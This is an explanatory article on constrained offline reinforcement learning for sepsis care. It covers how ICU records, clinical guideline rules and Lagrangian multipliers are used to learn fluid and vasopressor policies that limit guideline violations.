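# Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning with Clinical Guideline Rules in Sepsis Care

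## Sepsis treatment as a decision problem learned from hospital records

Constrained offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data alone to learn a policy, which is a rule for making sequential decisions, while keeping some unwanted kind of decision below a set limit. In sepsis care, the decisions are doses of fluids and drugs, and the data are the records of intensive care units (ICUs). The unwanted decisions break clinical guidelines, such as those of the international Surviving Sepsis Campaign. Researchers add the limit because a policy trained only to improve survival can recommend doses that clinicians regard as unsafe.

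### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) identifies it by a suspected infection together with a rise of two points or more in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA grades six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, and a higher total means worse organ function. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revises the score. The revision keeps the six systems but changes the thresholds, so totals from the two versions are not directly comparable.

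Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Lactate is a substance in the blood whose level often rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Septic shock is the subset of sepsis in which, despite adequate fluid, a patient needs drugs to hold MAP at 65 mm Hg or above and has a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. More than 40 percent of these patients die in hospital.

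Clinicians support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions, add volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional order of treatment: set a pressure target, give fluid until it brings no further improvement, then start vasopressors if the shock persists. How to balance the two is still disputed. According to Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, accumulated fluid can cause organ failure, and vasopressors can cause bleeding and stroke if they raise blood pressure too high.

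### One patient, three decisions

The usual mathematical form of this problem comes from the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps and treats each step as one decision. The table shows three steps for an invented patient with pneumonia.

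| Step | State at the start of the step | Action during the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hours 0–4) | MAP 57, lactate 4.2, SOFA 6 | 1,000 mL fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 2 (hours 4–8) | MAP 61, lactate 3.5, SOFA 6 | 400 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.09 µg/kg/min | 0 |
| 3 (hours 8–12) | MAP 69, lactate 2.4, SOFA 8 | 100 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.05 µg/kg/min | +100 (the patient survives) |

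The state, s, is the patient information available to the learner at that moment. It consists of three numbers in this example and 48 variables in the AI Clinician. The action, a, is one of 25 cells in a grid of five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each treatment is "none" and the other four are dose ranges. The fluid ranges run from 1–50 mL to more than 530 mL in four hours, so the first decision in the table falls in the cell with the highest fluid level and no vasopressor.

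The reward, r, is zero until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, the return from step 1 is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 100, or about 98. It would have been about −98 if the patient had died.

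A policy, π, maps each state to a treatment or to a probability for each treatment. The behaviour policy is the one that clinicians followed in the records. The value Q(s,a) is the average return after action a in state s if all later actions follow a given policy. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

This arrangement is a Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. For ICU patients this is an approximation, since two people with the same readings can be ill in different ways. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) therefore treats the true state as hidden and estimates it from the measurements and notes recorded so far.

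### The hospital databases

Three public databases supply much of the data. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It contains vital signs at roughly hourly intervals, laboratory results, drugs, fluid balance, staff notes and dates of death (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The average hospital admission has 4,579 charted observations but only 380 laboratory measurements, so a learner has far more blood pressure readings than lactate results.

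MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 73,181 ICU stays from 2008 to 2019. Version 3.1 extends to 2022, according to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. Both databases cover 2008 to 2012, so a policy that does well on both has not passed two independent tests.

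The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers more hospitals over a shorter period. It contains 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals across the United States, which *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* dates to 2014 and 2015. Researchers in this field mainly use it to test whether a policy learned from Boston data carries over to other hospitals.

### How the AI Clinician set the pattern

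*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used deep reinforcement learning to derive sepsis treatment policies, but later work took its template from the AI Clinician, which followed in 2018.

Komorowski and colleagues trained their model on 80 percent of 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III. For each patient, they extracted up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm grouped similar four-hour snapshots of these data into 750 states. They estimated transition probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another, then computed the policy with the highest expected survival at 90 days.

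They tested the learned policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals in the eICU Research Institute Database, which is related to the public eICU database but larger. On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, with patients on vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in practice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. This evidence is all retrospective, since no patient was treated under the policy, and the developers called for prospective trials.

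The formulation has outlasted the model. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) reused the four-hour steps and the five-by-five grid with records from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Liang and colleagues still use four-hour steps and a single reward at the end, now +1 or −1, on all three public databases.

### Learning without trying

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. A program learning a game makes a bad move, loses, and lowers its estimate of that move. In intensive care, the bad move would be a dose given to a patient, so *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) rules out exploring treatments on patients in order to learn. The program must learn only from decisions that clinicians already made, which is why the method is called "offline".

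This causes a systematic error about rare actions. Suppose that in some state clinicians nearly always gave dose A, and 75 percent of those patients survived. Without discounting, dose A has a value of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. Only five patients received dose B, which has a true survival rate of 60 percent and so a value of 20. There is a 34 percent chance that at least four of the five survive, which would make B's estimated value 60 or 100, higher than A's. If the state has five rare doses like B, the chance that at least one of them looks better than A is about 87 percent.

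The learner selects the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to select whichever rare dose had the luckiest patients. Online, the next few patients would correct the mistake. Offline there are no next patients. The error also travels backwards through the stay, because a standard method such as Q-learning computes the value of each step from the best estimate at the following one:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ × (largest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′),

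where s′ is the next state. For doses that never occur in the records, a neural network extrapolates from other doses, and nothing in the data can contradict it. Yan and colleagues name this overvaluation of unseen actions as a source of unsafe recommendations in earlier medical work, though they cite it as a known problem and do not measure it.

Komorowski and colleagues discarded transitions that they had seen fewer than five times, but chance can still strongly affect estimates based on only five occurrences. Implicit Q-learning, which Liang and colleagues use, goes further by learning values only from recorded actions. It then imitates the recorded actions that did better than expected.

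### Why survival alone does not teach the rules

A policy that stays close to the records can still break clinical guidelines, because clinicians depart from them too. Festor and colleagues, who include several of the AI Clinician's developers, measured a related problem. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Clinicians had made one of these decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician, which was rewarded only for survival, did so in 20,079, only about 7% fewer.

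Part of the explanation is that a single outcome is weak evidence about a single dose. The AI Clinician's training set had 13,666 admissions of at most eighteen steps each. Spread over 750 states and 25 actions, that averages at most about thirteen decisions per combination. If breaking a rule lowers survival by one percentage point, distinguishing that effect from chance would take roughly 12,000 patients on each dose, so the estimated values may not reflect a real harm.

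The records can even make a violation look beneficial. Festor and colleagues found that untreated low blood pressure was more common in patients with lower SOFA scores and lower lactate. Such patients tend to survive anyway, and a learner that cannot fully adjust for their milder illness will attribute their survival to the lack of treatment. Some of these decisions may have been right, because a clinician can reasonably tolerate a low reading in someone who is otherwise well, and this is a reason to permit some violations but not to ignore them.

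Guidelines also protect against harms other than death. The reward for survival is +100 whether the patient leaves healthy or survives with a stroke. Some later studies reward improvements in the SOFA score instead, but Yan and colleagues object that a better total does not guarantee that every intermediate state is safe. The score can also worsen while the patient is getting better, as in the table above, where it rises from 6 to 8 because SOFA gives points for norepinephrine.

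### Adding a limit

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a separate cost. Let the violation cost C(s,a) be 1 when action a in state s breaks a guideline rule and 0 otherwise. For a stay of T steps, the learner looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T]

subject to E[(C(s₁,a₁) + … + C(s_T,a_T)) / T] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over patients whom the policy would treat. The violation limit, κ, is the largest average violation cost allowed; κ = 0.05 permits one rule-breaking decision in twenty. If a rule required some treatment whenever MAP is below 65, a policy that withheld both fluid and vasopressor at step 1 of the example, and broke no rule afterwards, would have a cost of one third for that patient. Yan and colleagues use a variant with several costs, each with its own limit, and they limit the discounted sum of each cost, so their limits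 are on a different scale from κ.

A fixed penalty is simpler than a constraint, but the designer cannot know in advance how many violations will remain. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error, and the retrained system still chose such decisions in 18,929 data points. With a constraint, the designer sets the permitted rate of violations, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty, called the multiplier λ, until the estimated rate meets that limit.

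How much protection this gives depends on how the rules are encoded, since guidelines are written for clinicians and C has to return a number for every state and action. It also depends on how strictly the limit is enforced, since a limit on the average over many patients may not protect an individual patient. Faulty data may be the hardest problem, because missing blood pressures or skewed treatment patterns in the records affect both the policy and the estimate of how often it breaks the rules.

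## Turning guideline sentences into a violation cost

### How the guidelines grade their advice

The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) and the Society of Critical Care Medicine jointly run the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (SSC). The campaign's March 2026 guidelines for adults contain 129 statements, 46 of them new, according to ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026). The panel had 69 members from 23 countries, and a recommendation passed only if at least 80 percent of eligible members agreed. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the full text and the panel's reasons.

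The verb in a guideline statement shows how strong the recommendation is. "We recommend" marks a strong recommendation, meaning that nearly all patients in that situation should receive or avoid the treatment. "We suggest" marks a conditional recommendation, which earlier editions called "weak". Most patients should receive the treatment, but the right choice can vary with the patient's values, the clinical circumstances and the hospital's resources.

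The panel separately grades the certainty of the evidence behind each statement, from high to very low. A strong recommendation can rest on poor evidence. For example, the panel recommends antimicrobial drugs within an hour for septic shock on very low certainty, because the condition kills so many patients. It only suggests adding vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to rising doses of norepinephrine, although the evidence for that is of moderate certainty. A designer who turns statements into rules therefore needs both the strength of each recommendation and the certainty of its evidence.

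Some passages have no grade. Those headed "In our practice" report what panel members do where evidence is limited, and Prescott and colleagues state that these passages are not guidance.

### Fluid and vasopressor statements in 2021 and 2026

Systems built before March 2026 could use only the 2021 edition or an older one. Much of the text on fluids and vasopressors is the same, but the new statements affect decisions that a treatment policy makes at every step.

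| Subject | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| First fluid | Suggests at least 30 mL/kg of crystalloid (salt solution) within 3 hours | Same suggestion, low certainty |
| Order of treatment | No separate statement | Suggests fluid first, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low; very low certainty, with an exception for unstable shock |
| Pressure target | Recommends an initial MAP of 65 mm Hg | Same recommendation, with a tolerance of about 5 mm Hg |
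| Pressure target from age 65 | No separate statement | Suggests an initial MAP of 60–65 mm Hg, low certainty |
| First vasopressor | Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine |
| Second vasopressor | Suggests vasopressin if MAP stays too low on norepinephrine | Suggests vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are escalating, moderate certainty |

Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, point out that recent editions had already lowered the grade of the fluid statement, and that a fixed volume may still overload some patients with fluid.

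### From a sentence to a function

The 2026 fluid statement covers adults with septic shock or "sepsis-induced hypoperfusion", meaning inadequate blood flow to the tissues caused by sepsis. A clinician can act on the statement as written, but a programmer has to settle six matters before turning it into a violation cost.

1. Patients covered. Signs of hypoperfusion include a MAP below 65, a systolic pressure below 90 or a raised lactate level. The traditional lactate threshold for giving fluid was 4 mmol/L, but the panel now asks clinicians to consider fluid between 2 and 4 as well. A patient with a MAP of 70 and a lactate of 3 falls under the rule with one threshold and outside it with the other.
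2. Measured variables. The rule needs blood pressure, lactate, body weight, height and the volume of crystalloid given so far. A record of total fluid intake may also include blood products and the fluid in which nurses dilute drugs.
3. Units. Records give millilitres and the guideline gives millilitres per kilogram. The panel advises using actual body weight up to a body mass index of 30, and adjusted or ideal weight above it. An 80 kg patient who is 1.7 m tall should get 2.4 litres, but one who is 1.5 m tall should get 1.9.
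4. Time window. The three hours need a starting point that a computer can find. Clinicians start from the moment they recognise sepsis, while researchers usually estimate the onset afterwards from the records.
5. Numerical cut-off. The programmer must decide whether 29 mL/kg counts as a violation.
6. Exceptions. The panel tells clinicians to consider individual characteristics when they choose the volume, but gives no list. Heart failure looks like an obvious exemption. However, Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis in which patients who did not get 30 mL/kg within three hours had higher odds of dying, and this included patients with heart failure.

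With these choices made, the cost for the step in which the window closes is

C(s,a) = 1 if the rule covers the patient, no exception applies and F + f(a) < 30 × W,

and 0 otherwise. F is the crystalloid given before this step in millilitres, f(a) is the volume that action a adds before the window closes, and W is the dosing weight in kilograms.

### Costs on actions, states and sequences

An action cost depends on what the policy does in the current state. For example, it can penalize giving the highest vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. A single row of data is enough to check for this violation.

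A state cost depends only on the patient's state, not on the action. It might be 1 whenever MAP is below 60, and thresholds for oxygen saturation or urine output can take the same form. Such a cost measures something close to harm, but a patient who arrives with a MAP of 50 incurs it before the policy has made any decision. If many patients arrive in that condition, it may be impossible for any policy to meet a low cost limit.

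Sequence costs, such as the cost of violating "no vasopressors before adequate fluids", also depend on earlier treatment. Suppose two 80 kg patients both have a MAP of 58 and a lactate of 3.5, and the policy starts norepinephrine in both. One has already received 2,500 mL of fluid and the other 500 mL. If the state contains only the current measurements, the two cases are identical, so C(s,a) is the same for both and wrong for one of them.

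The remedy is to put the running total in the state. After each step, the program updates it with F′ = F + f(a), where f(a) is now the crystalloid given during the whole step. The rule then becomes an ordinary cost on state and action:

C(s,a) = 1 if F < 30 × W, action a includes a vasopressor and the shock is not unstable.

This formula is stricter than either of the guideline statements it combines. The 2026 statement on order calls for an initial dose of fluid before vasopressors but gives no volume. The 30 mL/kg figure comes from the separate statement on first fluid. A second difficulty is that F in a hospital record is the fluid that clinicians gave. When the program checks a learned policy at hour 8, it evaluates the policy's vasopressor using the clinicians' fluid, even if the policy would have given more.

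In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) addressed sudden jumps in vasopressor dose. A rapid increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse. They counted jumps between no vasopressor and the highest of five dose levels within one step. In a test set of 2,160 patients from MIMIC-III, clinicians made such a jump in 2.6 percent of patients, while a policy trained without regard to jumps made one in 35 percent. Jia and colleagues then included the change from the previous dose in the state and modified the training objective to penalize large changes. The rate fell to 7.9 percent, still three times the clinicians' rate.

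### The four hazards of the AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues defined their four hazardous decisions by asking what underdosing and overdosing of each drug would look like, and had expert clinicians refine the answers over several rounds. They did not derive the decisions from guideline statements. They used central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, measured in mm Hg, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

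| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

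These rules are narrower than the guideline's MAP target of 65. An untreated patient with a MAP of 58 triggers none of them. Festor and colleagues deliberately kept the rules narrow because they wanted decisions that are "obviously" dangerous. Even so, clinicians made decision A in more than half of the cases where they could have.

Festor and colleagues found that the original AI Clinician chose hazards A, B and D less often than clinicians did, with no significant difference for C. Because there is no agreed definition of low or high blood pressure, they repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds and found the same pattern. After retraining with penalties, the policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which they interpreted as probably correcting untreated low pressure. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because only the new value includes the penalties.

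Clinicians may also have had good reasons other than milder illness for some of these decisions. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude dying patients whose clinicians had stopped treatment, but expect that some remained in the data with their low blood pressure untreated. Patients with bleeding around the brain may need an abnormally high blood pressure. The rules contain no exception for either group.

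Hazard A also shows why a designer might want rules from outside the records. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) describes a safety constraint against treatments that clinicians never or rarely gave. Such a constraint could limit decision B, which clinicians made in only 2.5 percent of the relevant cases, but it would do little against decision A, because clinicians usually left those patients untreated.

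### Binary or graded, summed or separate

With a binary cost, the average is the share of decisions that break a rule, so the limit κ is easy to read. But for an 80 kg patient, 2,350 mL and no fluid at all both cost 1, although the first misses the target by 50 mL and the second by 2,400. A graded cost distinguishes them. For the fluid rule it could be

C = max(0, 1 − F / (30 × W)),

with F now the total at the end of the window. The cost is then 0.02 for 2,350 mL, 0.58 for 1,000 mL and 1 for nothing. The limit becomes harder to read, however. An average of 0.05 across patients could mean that one patient in twenty gets no fluid, or that every patient gets 2,280 mL. The first is far more dangerous.

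Coarse dose levels can also make a graded penalty effectively binary. Jia and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the dose change beyond 0.75 µg/kg/min. If the median of each level stands for the dose, as in their description of a jump, the five doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a change between 0 and 0.786 exceeds the threshold, by 0.036. A change from 0.04 to 0.786 is 0.746, so it goes unpenalised, though the two changes are nearly the same for the patient.

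With several rules, the designer can add the costs together under one limit or give each rule its own limit. Adding them lets the learner offset more violations of one rule with fewer of another. For example, the clinicians' counts for the four hazards sum to 22,489. A policy that halved the count for hazard A, left B and C unchanged, and gave the highest fluid dose in all 9,409 cases at risk of hazard D would have a total of 20,566. It would look safer than the clinicians by this measure, even though it would give too much fluid in the cases where more fluid is most likely to harm.

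One decision can also break two rules. A patient with a MAP of 50 and a CVP of 4 who gets neither treatment meets the definitions of both A and C. The summed cost is then 2, although a clinician would probably call this one mistake.

Separate limits prevent such trades, but each needs enough data. Hazard C could occur at only 661 of 984,269 data points, so any estimate of a new policy's rate there will be rough. Whether a policy meets a limit also depends on the denominator. Hazard A makes up 1.6 percent of all the clinicians' decisions but 54 percent of their decisions for patients with a MAP below 55. Their practice would therefore meet a 5 percent limit over all decisions but not over decisions for patients at risk. When a rule rarely applies, it is more informative to limit the rate among patients at risk.

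### An 80 kg patient in four-hour steps

For an 80 kg patient of average height, the fluid statement comes to 30 × 80 = 2,400 mL in three hours. A program given only the total for each four-hour step cannot calculate how much fluid the patient had received by hour 3. Yan and colleagues also use four-hour steps.

There are two simple ways to adapt the rule. The lenient version requires 2,400 mL by the end of the step. The strict version requires 3,200 mL, because it assumes a constant infusion rate, and a patient who receives 2,400 mL by hour 3 at that rate would receive 3,200 mL by hour 4. The table applies both versions to four invented patients, each weighing 80 kg.

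| Hours 0–3 | Hours 3–4 | Total | Guideline statement | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mL | 0 mL | 2,400 mL | met | met | broken |
| 1,800 mL | 600 mL | 2,400 mL | broken | met | broken |
| 2,200 mL | 1,000 mL | 3,200 mL | broken | met | met |
| 750 mL | 250 mL | 1,000 mL | broken | broken | broken |

With four-hour totals, the lenient version is the better choice. It misses late treatment, but it never penalises a patient who got the full volume in time. The strict version can make both errors, and it pushes the policy towards 40 mL/kg, a third more than the guideline minimum.

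The action grid also causes a problem because the highest fluid level in the AI Clinician covers everything above 530 mL in four hours. Doses of 600 mL and 2,400 mL are therefore the same action and must have the same cost. A designer can require the highest level until the running total reaches 2,400 mL, but that rule only checks that the policy is giving a lot of fluid and can't show whether the amount is enough.

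Windows and steps may also start and end at different times. If a clinician recognises sepsis two hours into a four-hour step, the three-hour window closes one hour into the next step. Hourly steps would remove most of these difficulties because the window would cover three steps, but the action levels would also need finer volume divisions.

The designer must also decide how often to count a violation. Suppose a stay has eighteen steps and the cost is 1 only in the step when the window closes. A policy that withheld the initial fluid from nine patients in ten, and broke no other rule, would have an average cost per step of 0.9 / 18 = 0.05 and pass a limit of 5 percent. If the cost recurs at every later step until the patient has received the fluid, the same omission adds far more to the average, but the policy may give fluid late, when the patient no longer needs it, to stop the cost. Counting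 each violation once and dividing by the number of patients to whom the rule applies avoids both problems.

### Cases that strain the rules

In unstable shock, the 2026 text allows vasopressors and fluid to be given at the same time, case by case. It sets no numerical threshold for unstable shock, which clinicians are to recognise by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin, an ashen appearance, confusion and severely reduced blood pressure. Blood pressure is the easiest of these to find in a database, while skin colour is recorded in the nursing notes, if at all. A designer might therefore define unstable shock as a MAP below 50 mmHg, but some unstable patients have a higher pressure. The program would then count a violation when the policy gives those patients vasopressors and fluid together, even where the guideline allows it.

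The evidence for giving fluid first is thin. Prescott and colleagues cite CLOVERS, a multicentre randomised trial that found no difference in 90-day mortality between early and delayed vasopressors, and list five more trials in progress. A rule on the order of treatment may therefore need revising soon.

The blood pressure rule now depends on age. A program written from the 2021 edition might count a violation whenever a patient with a MAP below 65 mm Hg goes untreated. A 72-year-old with a MAP of 62 is now within the suggested range, so the program would penalize the policy for withholding an unnecessary vasopressor. The tolerance of 5 mm Hg makes 60 a reasonable lower bound for younger adults too, so the age groups differ mainly in the upper bound, which is around 70 for younger adults and 65 for older ones.

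The trial behind the lower range assigned patients aged 65 and over to a mean arterial pressure target of 60–65 mmHg or to usual care. The low-target group averaged 67 mmHg, against 73 under usual care, received less vasopressor and had a similar death rate (41.0 percent against 43.8). A program that counted every reading above 65 as a violation would have marked much of even this group's care as wrong.

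The guidance on when to start vasopressin is even vaguer. The 2026 statement refers to "escalating doses" of norepinephrine without specifying a dose. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* says guidelines recommend starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25–0.50 µg/kg/min. *ABC’S of AI* says the guidelines only note that some clinicians start it in that range. A programmer who relied on the first reading would encode a description of practice as a rule. In the 2026 edition, panel members who use vasopressin report starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, with an interquartile range of 0.2–0.5.

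A reinforcement learning study has since supported starting vasopressin earlier. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals, including MIMIC and eICU data, and divided each stay into one-hour steps. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reports that clinicians started vasopressin in 31 percent of patients, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37. The learned rule would have started it in 87 percent, at a median dose of 0.20. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

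This result is observational and larger than earlier trials would suggest. *ABC'S of AI* advises caution about OVISS, citing pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician interviewed by CHEST Physician, thinks the study supports starting vasopressin early but does not prove that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians.

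This disagreement makes vasopressin timing a poor candidate for a constraint until randomised trials report. A rule that forbids vasopressin below a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 would count at least half of the starts that OVISS favoured as violations. A rule that requires vasopressin by 0.25 would count more than half of the clinicians' starts as violations. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial that compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4, both within current US practice. The AI Clinician's grid cannot express either rule, because it converts all vasopressors into one norepinephrine-equivalent dose.

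### Whether a weak recommendation should be a constraint

The panel's explanation of its grades is a reason not to attach a violation cost to conditional recommendations. Prescott and colleagues write that these recommendations are less suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement, and that a substantial proportion of patients would not want the treatment. A learner is supposed to identify those patients. A constraint that forces it towards the average advice may remove the benefit that justified learning from records, and it preserves any errors in the advice.

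The 30 mL/kg figure illustrates the risk. It rests on observational studies, and no prospective trial has compared different initial volumes. ESICM's own 2025 guideline suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg, while the SSC edition suggests *at least* 30. If a designer encoded both, only a volume of exactly 30 mL/kg would avoid a violation. The SSC panel defends its wording by arguing that most patients with low blood pressure and poor blood flow benefit from at least this much, and that harm generally comes with far larger volumes, such as more than 50 mL/kg.

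One argument in favour is that the learner's evidence is also observational. A policy that departs from the 30 mL/kg rule relies on estimates from one or two databases, often with few patients behind each estimate. The panel considered many studies, and at least four fifths of its voting members agreed. Low certainty about the rule is therefore no reason to trust a learned exception more. A limit above zero also still allows exceptions, and it leads the learner to use them where the estimated benefit is greatest.

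A violation cost that used only strong recommendations would contain very few rules. Most of the strong recommendations on fluids and vasopressors concern which product to use, such as crystalloids first, no starches, and norepinephrine before dopamine. A policy that chooses only fluid volumes and norepinephrine-equivalent doses cannot violate these. The main strong recommendation it can violate is the MAP target of 65 mmHg, and nearly everything else that affects its doses is a weak recommendation.

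The form of the cost should depend on the strength of the recommendation. Strong recommendations and obvious hazards, such as leaving a MAP of 50 untreated, can each have a binary cost with its own tight limit. A weak recommendation, such as giving 30 mL/kg of fluid, suits a graded cost with a looser limit, and clinicians should review the cases in which the policy departs from it. If a patient still has poor blood flow after the first 30 mL/kg, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, so neither counts as a violation.

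## How the Lagrangian multiplier trades benefit against violations

### From a limit to a price

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and C̄(π) its average violation cost per decision. The constrained problem asks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those with C̄(π) ≤ κ. Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the Lagrangian method combines the two quantities by putting a price on violations:

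L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C̄(π) − κ), where λ ≥ 0.

The learner looks for the policy with the largest L when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest. If a policy exceeds the limit, the term in brackets is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound and the policy scores minus infinity. If a policy is within the limit, the term is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0 and the policy scores its return, J(π). The highest-scoring policy therefore solves the constrained problem.

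Algorithms usually work in the opposite order. They fix λ, find the best policy for that λ, and then adjust λ. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) treats this as a repeated game between a player who picks policies and a player who picks λ. Both orders give the same result if at least one policy stays strictly below the limit and the learner may mix policies, which means drawing one at random for each patient and following it for the whole stay.

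The correction comes from the slope of L with respect to λ, which is κ − C̄(π). Since λ should make L small, it moves against that slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C̄(π) − κ)),

where the step size η is a small positive number. The multiplier rises when the policy breaks rules more often than κ allows, falls when it breaks them less often, and never goes below zero.

At the solution, λ × (C̄(π) − κ) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the policy uses its whole allowance of violations, or λ is zero, which means the best policy would meet the limit even if it weren't imposed.

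A fixed penalty uses the same formula, but the designer chooses λ and the algorithm never updates it. Le and colleagues prove that, under the conditions above and when the limit changes the solution, every positive λ has a matching limit with the same optimal policies, and vice versa. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in what the designer has to know. A fixed penalty requires knowing how many reward points to deduct for a violation, such as Festor and colleagues' 30, while a limit requires an acceptable violation rate, which clinicians can discuss without knowing anything about the reward.

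### Ten patient groups

Suppose a policy makes one decision for each of ten equal-sized groups of patients. Breaking the rule raises the expected value by 0.20 in group A, 0.12 in group B and 0.05 in group C. Breaking it gains nothing in the other seven groups, and the policy follows the rule there. Each group contributes (gain − λ) / 10 to L if the policy breaks the rule and nothing if it complies. The best policy therefore breaks the rule wherever the gain exceeds λ.

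| Multiplier λ | Groups where the policy breaks the rule | Violation rate | Average gain over full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A, B, C | 30% | 0.037 |
| 0.05 to 0.12 | A, B | 20% | 0.032 |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | A | 10% | 0.020 |
| Above 0.20 | none | 0% | 0 |

Without a limit, 30 percent of decisions break the rule. With a limit of κ = 0.10, the policy keeps only the violation in group A, and λ can lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.20. The limit lowers the average value by 0.017.

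The update moves λ into this range without using the gains. With η = 0.45 and λ starting at zero, the violation rate is initially 0.30, which is 0.20 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.45 × 0.20 to 0.09. Group C then complies, which lowers the rate to 0.20, so λ rises by 0.045 to 0.135. Group B then complies too, the rate equals the limit, and λ stops changing.

A fixed penalty of 0.15 would have given the same policy here. But at another hospital, the gains might be 0.30, 0.25 and 0.16. With the fixed penalty, the policy would then commit violations in all three groups, whereas a learned λ would rise above 0.25 and bring the violation rate back to 10 percent.

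A violation limit of 0.15 shows why the theory needs mixed policies. Policies that treat everyone in a group alike can have violation rates of 10 or 20 percent, but not 15. The multiplier moves back and forth around 0.12, where the benefit of breaking the rule for group B equals the penalty. The optimal solution breaks the rule for a randomly chosen half of group B. This is mathematically sound, but it means that two patients with identical records receive different treatment at random, and a hospital may prefer the 10 percent policy.

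### Why multipliers from different studies are not comparable

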